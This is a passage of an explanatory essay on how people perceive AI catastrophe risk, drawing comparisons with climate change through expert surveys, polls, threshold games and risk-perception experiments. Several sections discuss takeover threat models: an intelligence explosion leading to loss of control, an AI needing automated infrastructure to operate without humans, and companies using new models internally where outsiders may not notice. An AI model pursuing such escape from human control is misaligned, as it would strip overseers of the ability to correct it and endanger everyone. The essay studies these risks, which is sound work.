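| Delphi panel | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2030 | 21.5% |

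News coverage rarely makes these distinctions clear. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic saw more than a 10 percent chance of extinction "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the article changed this to "this decade", which moved the end of the period from 2036 to about 2030.

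Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). A reader could end up in Ben's position, unsure of the probability but with good reason to take the risk seriously, or could dismiss the number as meaningless.

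### What the experts disagree about

Saeri and colleagues also asked the whole panel to choose the three AI risks that worried them most. Only 26.8 percent of the experts picked the top choice, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the concentration of power (23.5 percent) and disinformation (22.1 percent). If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 percent on average, so the top choice got about twice the share expected by chance.

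This spread shows that experts disagree about which danger to put first, which is different from disagreeing about whether AI is dangerous. An expert who chose disinformation may still think that AI weapons could kill a million people. But a voter who hears about bioweapons from one expert, surveillance from another and job losses from a third may find it hard to tell what the experts want done.

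People disagree more sharply about whether AI could cause extinction than about its effect on jobs. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, and had two people check a sample of the results. The guests drew 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, and the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs, compared with 37 percent for jobs.

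The podcast guests disagreed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed on what AI could do at the time. LeCun expected gradual progress, with defenses improving alongside attacks, as spam filters have. Yampolskiy thought permanent control of a superintelligence was as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that humanity would not get a second chance. These guests are not a representative sample of experts, but if such disputes are typical, evidence could in principle settle them. That may take a long time, because when an earlier project had experts with opposing views discuss AI risk for months, their views barely converged.

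*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) considers what happens if AI takes over AI research and compresses years of progress into months or less. The paper shows some agreement among people with different interests in the matter. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both warned about AI for years, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

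The paper's argument depends on a feedback loop in which AI models do research that produces better models, which then do more research. But good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The balance between these effects is measured by r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

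Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion could be impeded by obstacles such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that AI can't do, and training runs that take months. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would delay progress. They agree that an explosion is possible, that it could lead to loss of control and even extinction, and that governments should prepare. The paper doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, and they may not agree on one.

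The paper is not a consensus of the whole field. LeCun, whom the press often groups with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. The authors were also not a random sample of researchers, so the paper can't show how many others share their view. Hinton wrote in October, though, that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe that an intelligence explosion could happen soon, according to 董's Chinese news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*.

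Experts can also agree on what to do without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is. In another survey, more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent could both have given that answer.

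### Telling people what AI experts think

Researchers have done much less testing of how expert opinion affects concern about AI. The warnings that Engagious tested gave only the views of three famous executives, with no figure for agreement among experts.

Hearing the results of an expert survey could raise or lower a person's concern. The median American in the Rethink Priorities survey put the chance of extinction from AI at about 15 percent, while the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey said 10 percent for a broader set of outcomes. The researchers' figure might reassure someone who starts at 15 percent and assumes that experts are more alarmed, but it might worry someone who thought that only cranks took the risk seriously.

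The wording could matter too. "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" and "half of AI researchers see less than a 10 percent chance" are both fair summaries of the AI Impacts result. A good experiment would first ask people what they think experts believe, then randomly assign them to read one of these sentences or neither. If the results resembled those of the 27-country test, people would greatly revise their estimate of what experts believe, but their own worry would change very little.

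Comparing the 97 percent for climate directly with the 10 percent for AI would also be unfair. Climate scientists agree that warming is happening and that humans cause it, which is a claim about the present. They would probably agree much less about the chance that warming will destroy civilization. The closest AI equivalent would be a claim such as "AI already does a growing share of AI research", and agreement on that might be quite high.

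### When nobody knows where disaster begins

Uncertainty could prevent people from acting even if everyone accepted the danger. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed this in 2012 with a game in which groups of players had to contribute enough money to avoid a collective loss. The loss represented climate catastrophe, and the amount needed represented a threshold for dangerous warming.

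In a simplified version with invented numbers, ten players have €40 each and can each pay up to €20 into a common pot. If the pot falls short of €100, each player loses €20. If nine players have each paid €10, the last can pay €10 to avoid losing €20, and will do so. Everyone therefore has a reason to pay their share as long as they trust the others to pay theirs.

If the players know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from €50 to €150, each extra euro within that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 20 cents (1 percent of €20) to the player who pays the euro, so each player does better by paying nothing, whatever the others do. But it is worth €2 to all ten players together. If they all pay nothing, each loses €20 despite understanding the danger, whereas paying €15 each would have made them certain to avoid that loss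 and left everyone €5 better off.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups nearly always avoided disaster when players knew the threshold that would trigger it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but uncertainty about the location of the threshold made cooperation collapse. Barrett and Dannenberg offered this as an explanation for why countries agree on a common climate goal and then act as if they were blind to the risk.

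A 2014 follow-up found that cooperation depended on how wide the uncertainty was. In the simplified game, the dividing line is a range of €20, such as €90 to €110. At that width, an extra euro cuts the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth exactly €1 to the person paying. With a narrower range, it makes sense to pay if the others do. Better science could therefore change behavior by narrowing the range, without making anyone more afraid.

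AI developers may be in a similar position. Nobody knows how capable AI has to become before humans lose control of it, and each company can tell itself that one more model probably won't reach that point. Holding back may be harder for them than for the players, because a company that keeps going could make a fortune as well as avoid the cost of restraint. But a government can force companies within its borders to slow down, whereas the players had nobody to enforce an agreement. The game also suggests a reason for inaction unrelated to psychological distance, since the players could feel the threat keenly and still not pay.

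### Whether to wait for agreement

Some researchers think doubts about AI catastrophe are a good reason not to prioritize it. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written after leading experts issued a 2023 statement on extinction risk, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue superintelligence possible but extremely unlikely. They compare the case for prioritizing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite. An infinite harm outweighs any finite one at any probability above zero, so this reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice.

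That objection works against tiny probabilities, but less well against those many AI researchers give. Richards and colleagues point out that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because an impact is so unlikely. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. A 3 percent chance of extinction from AI would be 30,000 times as large, and would justify a good deal of precaution without assuming infinite stakes.

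Their better argument is that people would have time to react. To operate without humans, an AI would need automated mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping, which would take years to build. At each step, people could see the danger growing and intervene. Acting too early can also do harm. Limiting the open release of AI models, for example, might keep dangerous people from getting them but make the industry less transparent and help monopolies.

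Whether waiting makes sense depends on how likely a timely warning is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, has a 10 percent chance of happening, and can be prevented for 4 units, either now or after a timely warning. If a warning is certain, waiting costs only 0.4 units on average, because prevention is needed in only one case in ten. If the chance of a warning is 50 percent, waiting costs 5.2 units on average (10 percent of the midpoint between 4 and 100), so acting now is better. The two options cost the same on average when the chance of a warning is 62.5 percent. But for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 4 percent, waiting is better even if no warning ever comes.

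Economists often argue that uncertainty about climate change is a reason for more caution, because damage rises faster than temperature. If damage grows with the square of warming, exactly 3 degrees of warming causes 9 units of damage, while an even chance of 2 or 4 degrees causes 10 on average. This argument doesn't apply as directly to extinction, which either happens or doesn't. An even chance that the risk of extinction is 1 or 19 percent is no worse on average than a known risk of 10 percent.

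The argument for more caution about AI therefore depends mostly on timing. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare before they knew whether one was coming. They also point out that companies use their newest models internally first, where outsiders may not notice what is happening. They want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does and how fast the AI is improving. People who would rather wait also have reason to want these reports, because checkpoints don't help if nobody outside the company can see them.

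## Risk to me and risk to society

People can accept that a danger is real and still expect it to happen to somebody else. In 1984 Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed that the news media contribute to this, because reports about a hazard affect people's views of the risk to society much more than their views of the risk to themselves. They called this the impersonal impact hypothesis. Someone who reads about a wave of burglaries might decide that crime is a serious national problem and still not buy a better lock. Earlier research had disagreed about whether media coverage affects judgments of risk. If the hypothesis is right, the answer depends on which judgment is measured. Tyler and Cook tested the hypothesis in three studies, and the results supported it.

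Ignoring the news when judging one's own risk can be a mistake. Tyler (1984) argued in *Assessing the Risk of Crime Victimization* that people should not rely only on personal experience, because friends, neighbors and the media can tell them what has happened to others. How much they should learn from these accounts depends on how similar their own situation is. For example, news of burglaries in another city is weak evidence about the risk on one's own street.

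### The same gap in climate surveys

In April 2026, 45 percent of 1,068 American adults expected global warming to harm them a great deal or a moderate amount, according to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). More expected such harm to people in their community (51 percent), people in developing countries (62 percent) and future generations (68 percent).

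The gap is proportionally larger for severe harm. In a December 2025 YouGov poll of 1,126 adults, 16 percent expected climate change to do them a large amount of harm within 50 years, while 41 percent expected it to do that much harm to the world. Yet 47 percent thought they would see catastrophic impacts in their lifetime. At least 31 percent therefore expected to see catastrophic impacts but did not expect a large amount of harm to themselves within 50 years.

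Many of these answers may be correct. Warming will do more damage later in the century, and people in a rich country can afford better protection than people in a poor one. Comparisons with similar people are more revealing. *Meta-analytical evidence of a self–other discrepancy in climate change-related risk perceptions* (Bergquist, Sandlund and Bjälkebring, 2026) combined 83 comparisons covering 70,337 people in 17 countries. In 81 of them, people rated their own risk lower than other people's, and the average difference was medium-sized (d = -0.54). The difference was smaller when people compared themselves with specific people, such as neighbors, than with their compatriots or all of humanity. The two exceptions were studies of farmers in China and South Korea whom climate change had already affected directly, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Most people believe climate change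 primarily affects others*.

Most people can correctly say that their risk is below average. Suppose that two of the ten households in a village are by the river and have a 60 percent chance of flooding, while the other eight have a 5 percent chance. The average is 16 percent, so those eight would be right to say that their risk is below average. But if every household estimated its own risk correctly, the estimates would still average 16 percent. If they averaged less, the village as a whole would be too optimistic, but we couldn't tell from the average which households were wrong. Bergquist makes a similar point about the meta-analysis, since the studies did not measure anyone's actual risk.

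### What people expect AI to do to them

In polls about AI, the size of the gap between perceived risk to society and perceived risk to oneself depends heavily on the questions. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that included 800 employed adults, 71 percent of white-collar workers and 73 percent of blue-collar workers thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30 percent of all workers were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete.

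The gap shrinks to eight points when both questions have the same form. In the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57 percent of adults called AI bad for society and 49 percent called it bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH. Seventeen percent called it extremely bad for society and 15 percent extremely bad for themselves.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 Sentience Institute survey that allows a rough comparison with climate change. The table shows the survey's results, as BroBible reported them, beside the 2026 climate figures.

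| Who would suffer harm | Global warming, 2026 | AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations | 68% | 74.7% |
| People in the United States | 58% | 70.4% |
| The person answering | 45% | 58.7% |

The gap between future generations and oneself is 23 points for warming and 16 for AI. The surveys were three years apart and worded differently, so the smaller gap for AI may not mean much. But these results give no sign that Americans feel especially safe from AI.

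These gaps were each measured at a single moment, but the impersonal impact hypothesis is about change. If it applies to AI, heavy news coverage of AI should have raised people's worry about the country and left their worry about themselves nearly unchanged. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans in Quinnipiac's polls who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, while the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose from 21 to 30 percent. The first increase is 5 points larger, but that difference could easily be chance, since the margins of error in the second poll alone were 3.3 and 4.3 points.

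Other polls also show personal worry rising. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup article, reports that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The share of adults who expect AI to mean fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years also rose seven points, from 64 to 71 percent, but over nearly two years (Pew Research Center, 2026). These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the hypothesis, in which personal worry should barely change. But workers also learn about AI from using it and from watching their employers adopt it, so the polls can't show how much of the increase came from the news.

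### When the gap is a mistake about jobs

Suppose 30 percent of workers will lose their jobs to AI over the next ten years. If workers judged their own chances accurately, their estimates would average 30 percent, but individual estimates would differ. Of 100 workers, 40 might do work that AI can mostly take over and have a 60 percent chance of losing their jobs, while the other 60 have a 10 percent chance. Expected job losses would be 24 in the first group and 6 in the second, for a total of 30. The 60 safer workers would be right to consider themselves less at risk than the average worker.

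If workers all agreed that 30 percent of them would lose their jobs, but their estimates of their own risk averaged 15 percent, the two figures couldn't both be right. The personal estimates might be too low, because people like to think they are hard to replace. Or the societal estimate might be too high, because workers understand their own jobs well but have picked up an exaggerated idea of the risk to others from the news. The second explanation is quite plausible under the impersonal impact hypothesis, in which the news mainly affects the societal estimate.

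The 40-point gap in the Quinnipiac poll does not show a contradiction of this kind. The 70 percent who expected fewer opportunities are a share of people, not of jobs. If everyone correctly expected AI to eliminate one job in ten, everyone would predict fewer jobs, but most would have little reason to fear for their own. Employers can also shrink their workforce by hiring fewer people, which hurts people looking for a first job more than people who are already employed. That may be partly why 81 percent of Generation Z expected fewer opportunities, compared with 66 percent of baby boomers.

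Testing for a contradiction requires people's estimates of their own risk. Hartley and colleagues found that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. If these estimates are accurate on average, a fifth of the workforce will lose their jobs in that time, which would be an extraordinary upheaval. So workers on the whole don't seem to be underestimating their own risk and may well be overestimating it, although some may have answered 50 percent because they had no idea.

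Individual workers can still feel safe for bad reasons. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 73 percent of the public and the same share of AI experts expected fewer jobs for cashiers. But only 33 percent of the public expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62 percent of the experts, so a truck driver who felt safe would have disagreed with most experts. The figures for lawyers were 23 and 38 percent. The public was more pessimistic than the experts about teachers, however.

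### When the gap is a mistake about extinction

No occupation protects a person from human extinction, so their own risk from it is the chance that it happens while they would otherwise still be alive. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, and a 30-year-old has a 98 percent chance of surviving the decade otherwise. Their chance of dying in the extinction is then at least 0.10 × 0.98, or 9.8 percent. Someone who puts humanity's risk at 10 percent and their own at 1 percent would need a very good explanation. Expecting to survive in a bunker would not explain the difference, because humanity is not extinct if anyone survives.

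Over a longer period, people can reasonably think their own risk is lower than humanity's. The median American in the Rethink Priorities survey gave a 15 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. If that risk is spread evenly over the 74 years from 2026, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 will be alive for 50 of them, so their own risk is about 10 percent. For a 60-year-old who expects to live to 85, it is about 5 percent. The two risks can also reasonably differ for smaller catastrophes. If an AI-designed pandemic killed one person in ten, the average person's risk of dying in it would be a tenth of the chance that it happened, and a healthy person living on a remote farm could reasonably expect to be safer than most.

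The published polls allow only an indirect check on whether people exempt themselves from extinction. In the ABC poll, 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction, but only 15 percent called AI extremely bad for them personally, and only 17 percent called it extremely bad for society. If everyone answered all three questions, at least 18 percent saw a high risk of extinction without calling AI extremely bad for themselves, and at least 16 percent saw a high risk without calling it extremely bad for society. People who were exempting only themselves would have rated AI much worse for society than for themselves, but the two ratings were nearly the same. More likely, respondents were rating AI as it is today, or using "high risk" loosely to express alarm.

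Belief in extinction from climate change is easier to reconcile with low personal risk. A quarter of YouGov's respondents thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction, more than the 16 percent who expected a large amount of harm to themselves within 50 years. These answers are compatible because such an extinction might be centuries away, but that explanation doesn't work for someone who expects AI to cause extinction within ten years.

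### Jobs and children against extinction

A campaigner could make AI risk more personal by talking about different risks, such as threats to people's jobs and children. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this approach with 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

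Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also performed the most consistently across different wordings. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but the theme ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers campaign on the issue and work for organizations including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations. Their paper's stated aim is to mobilize the public to demand AI regulation, including protection against catastrophe, and they present the test as confirming a strategy the paper has already argued for. The ranking could still be right. The researchers take extinction risk seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to lose.

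The bigger limitation is that the method measures only relative preference. Even if none of the 18 messages would lead anyone to sign a petition, one would still rank first. The study had no control group and did not measure what participants did afterwards. With only three messages per theme, one poor message can also distort a theme's score. For example, a message about an AI therapist making someone doubt reality sharply lowered the mental health average.

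The ranking also can't show that personal relevance made the difference. Losing a job is more familiar and easier to believe in than extinction, and messages about it don't require people to think about their own death. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and engage more readily with information they can connect to themselves, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of either mechanism for AI.

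Their focus groups also found a problem for the strategy, which was that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Similarly, in Menon and Zhang's experiment, reading about automation raised concern about job loss without changing support for policies.

Even if worry about jobs leads to political pressure, that pressure may not reduce the risk of catastrophe. It could lead to retraining grants, for example, which might help laid-off accountants but would do nothing to keep an AI model under control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope the pressure will produce general safeguards, such as independent audits and safety tests before companies release a model. They compare this with how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a broader environmental agenda. They also recognize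 that the effort could stop at narrow measures such as age limits on chatbots.

People may not need to feel personally threatened to want regulation. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of adults thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 69 percent of workers were not very or not at all concerned about their own jobs. If workers held the same views on regulation as all adults, at least 43 percent of them wanted more regulation without being very concerned about their jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group they call World Guardians, who worry about AI's effect on society and future generations although they see their own jobs as fairly safe. World Guardians vote and sign petitions at high rates, but the researchers singled them out partly because of their civic activity, so these rates can't show that concern for society makes people act.

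### Writing oneself into the risk

Another approach keeps the risk the same and shows people how it would affect their own lives. Ashkinaze and colleagues did this with the As-If Machine, an AI writing tool they tested on science funding and satellite attacks. Participants describe their circumstances, and language models use the answers to write a story's opening and plan its plot. As each person continues the story, another model suggests the next few words. Participants accepted only about 17 percent of these suggestions, so they did much of the writing themselves.

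Participants rated closeness with statements such as "I can clearly imagine how cuts to scientific funding could affect me, personally." A second group read a ready-made expert story, and a third used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
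|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

For satellites, the increase in policy support included willingness to vote against a candidate who cut security funding, but people reported this right after the exercise, and no one checked how they later voted. For science funding, the evidence of any effect is weak. Also, one of the two attitude questions was about how much American science had benefited the participant personally, which is not really a policy view.

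Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the results differed between the two subjects because closeness changes attitudes most when people have not yet made up their minds. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and attitudes to it were more closely tied to political ideology. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not vary how settled people's opinions were. If they are right, AI may be a hard subject for this method, because opinions about it already differ by party. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

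Making the risk personal also distracted some people from the policy. When the researchers asked participants what had not worked, about 13 percent of the substantive comments in the science experiment described thinking about their own predicament instead of science funding in general. In the satellite experiment, about 17 percent were complaints that the story showed disruption to participants' lives without explaining how an attack caused it or how policy could prevent it. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups also had trouble connecting a personal threat to politics.

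Others found the satellite stories implausible, and one participant called theirs "a bit too doomsday to be believable." A story about human extinction would probably draw that complaint more often. It would also be harder to personalize, because the satellite exercise worked by having people imagine how an ordinary day would change, and they couldn't imagine living through a day after everyone had died.

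## Direct experience of extreme weather and of chatbots

People who have been through a flood know how one can affect their lives. Weber thought people stayed calm about climate change partly because they lacked such experience, so concern should rise as more of them live through heat waves, floods and fires. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, but many people use chatbots, and in 2026 they could read about AI agents breaking into computer systems. How much any of this changes people's concern depends partly on how they learn about rare events.

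### Reading the odds and sampling them

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of choices between two options, such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Each point was worth two cents. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw only two buttons, one for each option, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that option. They could press as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

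| Sure option | Gamble | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |

In all three cases, the rare event (losing 32, winning 32 or winning nothing) had less influence on the students who had sampled. They were twice as likely to risk losing 32 and less than half as likely to try to win 32.

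One reason is that they stopped early. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times for each option. An outcome with a 10 percent probability has a 48 percent chance of never appearing in seven draws. Across the six problems in the experiment, 78 percent of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Students also gave more weight to their later draws. The second half of their draws predicted 75 percent of their final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

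Psychologists disagree about whether the first reason is enough. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, note that Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that people choose differently after sampling simply because small samples tend to miss rare events. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events more than this explains. In the choice about losing 32 points, the original data mostly fit Fox and Hadar's explanation. All 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 (46 percent) did, not far from the 36 percent among students who had read the odds.

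Public warnings that give accurate figures could correct people who are calm only because they have never seen a disaster. Such warnings may not be enough if people also give too little weight to the disasters they have seen.

### Twenty quiet years

If a town has a 1 percent chance of a severe flood each year, whatever happened the year before, someone who lives there for 20 years has an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) of never seeing one. Among 100 people who each live in a different town like this for 20 years, about 82 will see no flood and 18 will see at least one. Going by experience alone, the 82 would put the yearly risk at zero, and the 18 would put it at 5 percent or more. Every individual estimate would be wrong, although the average should be about right.

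A careful resident would learn little from 20 dry years. Suppose she at first thought a yearly flood risk of 1 percent and a risk of zero were equally likely. The chance of 20 dry years at a 1 percent risk is 0.82, so she should now think there is a 45 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent, which is 0.82/(0.82 + 1). She could learn more from an insurer, who would see about ten floods a year across a thousand such towns if the risk were 1 percent.

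Nobody can collect records of human extinction this way, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to learn from it. Anyone looking back on history will find that humanity has survived so far, even if only by luck. People therefore have to judge the danger from descriptions, such as forecasts and arguments, or from experience of something related but less serious.

Hertwig and colleagues note that when people read a description, they usually choose as if rare events were more likely than they are. Warnings about AI may not make people worry too much in the same way, because the students read exact odds and had no other information. People who hear that AI might kill everyone get conflicting odds, and may also have used a chatbot that morning without anything going wrong.

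### Heat, floods and fires

Extreme weather gives people experience of the hazard itself. In *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019) reviewed 73 papers to find out whether this experience changes people's views. Of the 32 papers that asked people about their own experience of unusual weather or its effects, 27 found that it was associated with their views on climate change. In general, people who thought they had experienced the effects of global warming were more concerned about it. Papers that used weather records had much less consistent results.

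Several studies found that people were more worried about climate change, or more convinced of it, during unusually warm weather, but the effect was small and soon faded. The largest study used survey data from 348,500 Americans between 1999 and 2017 and found slightly more worry in states with higher average temperatures. Most studies of rainfall found little or no effect.

Studies disagree about whether experiencing a disaster affects people's views on climate change. Several British studies linked being flooded to those views, but an earlier one did not. A flood in Boulder, Colorado, had no effect on local opinion, while people in New Jersey who had experienced a hurricane were more likely to support pro-climate candidates. In four American communities hit by tornadoes or wildfires, feeling harmed by the disaster affected people's views, but living close to the damage did not.

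People's existing opinions probably explain some of the gap between what they report and what the records show. Those who already worry about global warming are more likely to think they have experienced it. But in a Norwegian study, people's sense of how warm or wet a season had been closely matched the measurements, although their opinions about climate change also influenced it. The few studies that followed opinion over time are less open to this problem, and they generally found that experience had little or no effect. For example, unusual monthly temperatures did not predict how Americans' opinions changed between 2008 and 2011.

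Weather records may not describe what a person went through. The nearest weather station can be many miles away, and a flood recorded for a whole county may have reached only a few streets. Errors like these make a real effect harder to find.

### What people think caused the weather

A flood should change someone's view of climate change only if they think climate change contributed to it. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, using survey answers from 71,922 people in 68 countries. Participants rated how much climate change had increased the impact of floods, heat waves and other extreme weather in their country, and how strongly they supported five climate policies, including higher taxes on fossil fuels and the protection of forests. The researchers also estimated the share of each country's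 population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather over the past few decades.

People who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more supportive of climate policies. A country's exposure to five of the seven kinds of extreme weather did not predict support. Support was higher in countries with more wildfires and lower in countries with more heavy rain, but both links disappeared when the researchers controlled for each country's land area and belief in climate change.

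The comparison favors attribution, because Cologna and colleagues asked each person about it but could measure exposure only by country, and someone in a country with frequent floods may live where it doesn't flood. Attribution also overlaps with belief in climate change, which could produce this link just as it could produce the link between distance and inaction. The survey didn't ask about that belief, so the researchers couldn't rule this out for individuals.

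A newer American experiment used better measures of both exposure and behavior. Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, had 1,451 Democrats and Republicans choose between pairs of options that differed in how much money they would receive and how much carbon would be emitted. The researchers made the emissions real by trading emission certificates. The amounts were hidden in boxes that opened only while the mouse pointer was over them, so the researchers could time how long people looked at the carbon figures and the money figures separately. They also checked government records for extreme weather in each participant's county over the previous 30 days.

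Recent extreme weather made no overall difference to how much attention people paid to carbon, and it didn't widen or narrow the gap between the parties. Extending the window to as much as a year did not change this. Democrats had about twice the odds of Republicans of choosing the option that was better for the climate. People who attributed extreme weather to climate change spent relatively longer looking at the carbon figures, regardless of party.

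A British study found that floods mattered most to people who blamed climate change for them. In Wyss and colleagues' study, by contrast, extreme weather was associated with more attention to carbon among people who attributed it least to climate change, and with less attention among those who attributed it most. Cologna and colleagues found a similar pattern for droughts, floods and wildfires, though not for heat waves or tropical cyclones. Perhaps experience makes more difference to people who are not yet convinced. That could explain a lack of effect on people who are already convinced, but not why extreme weather was associated with less attention among them.

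Even where disasters change minds, governments may not respond. In Grossmann's *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change* (2023), a political science podcast, Howe says disasters mostly affect basic awareness. Another guest, Sam Rowan of Concordia University, found that heat and natural disasters did not seem to lead to climate policy reforms at any level of government.

### What a chat can show

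A heat wave is an example of the harm that climate scientists warn about, but an ordinary chat with an AI model is usually harmless and isn't a small-scale version of an AI catastrophe.

Suppose someone has had 1,000 chats, none of them harmful. If 3 in every 1,000 chats went badly, the probability of this would be 0.997^1000, or about 5 percent, so they can be fairly confident that the true rate for chats like theirs is lower. But they have learned very little about what a more capable model would do if it worked unsupervised for a week with access to a company's network, just as a student who presses only one of the two buttons learns very little about the other.

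Many people may not make this distinction. A polite chatbot that gets simple facts wrong could make the idea of AI taking over seem silly, but someone who watches a model finish a day's work in ten minutes may start to take the warnings seriously.

Chatbots can also harm people directly. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who couldn't stop using chatbots. Trouble with self-control, including dependence on chatbots and relapse after quitting, was the most common subject. But fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, loss of control and technical risks. So a bad experience with a chatbot may leave people worried about their own habits without making them afraid of AI catastrophe. The posts can't show how common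 either reaction is among users in general, because the members of these forums had joined because something troubled them.

### Why users and non-users differ

American adults who use AI tools are somewhat less worried about AI than those who do not, according to a May 2024 survey of 1,330 people. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked respondents how concerned they were about eight possible results of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had used a tool such as ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower on average, after adjusting for gender, education, income, party and several attitudes. Users differed more from non-users in their support for developing AI further, scoring 0.86 points higher on another seven-point scale.

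None of the eight concerns was about catastrophe. They included faked photos and audio clips meant to sway an election, phone scams, and kindergartners who prefer robot kittens to other children. The closest to a takeover was that robots might become conscious. Using a chatbot could make people less worried about these things without changing how likely they think extinction is. Palm and colleagues also cite a study in which people who knew more about AI were more supportive of self-driving cars and robotic surgery but not of autonomous weapons. So familiarity may not reassure people much about the most dangerous uses.

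Existing attitudes may explain the whole difference, since people who like new technology are more likely to try a chatbot and people who distrust AI companies may refuse to. Suppose that half the population are enthusiasts with an average concern of 4 and half are skeptics with an average of 5, and that using a chatbot changes nobody's mind. If 80 percent of the enthusiasts and 20 percent of the skeptics use one, users will average 4.2 and non-users 4.8. That gap is more than twice the one Palm and colleagues found.

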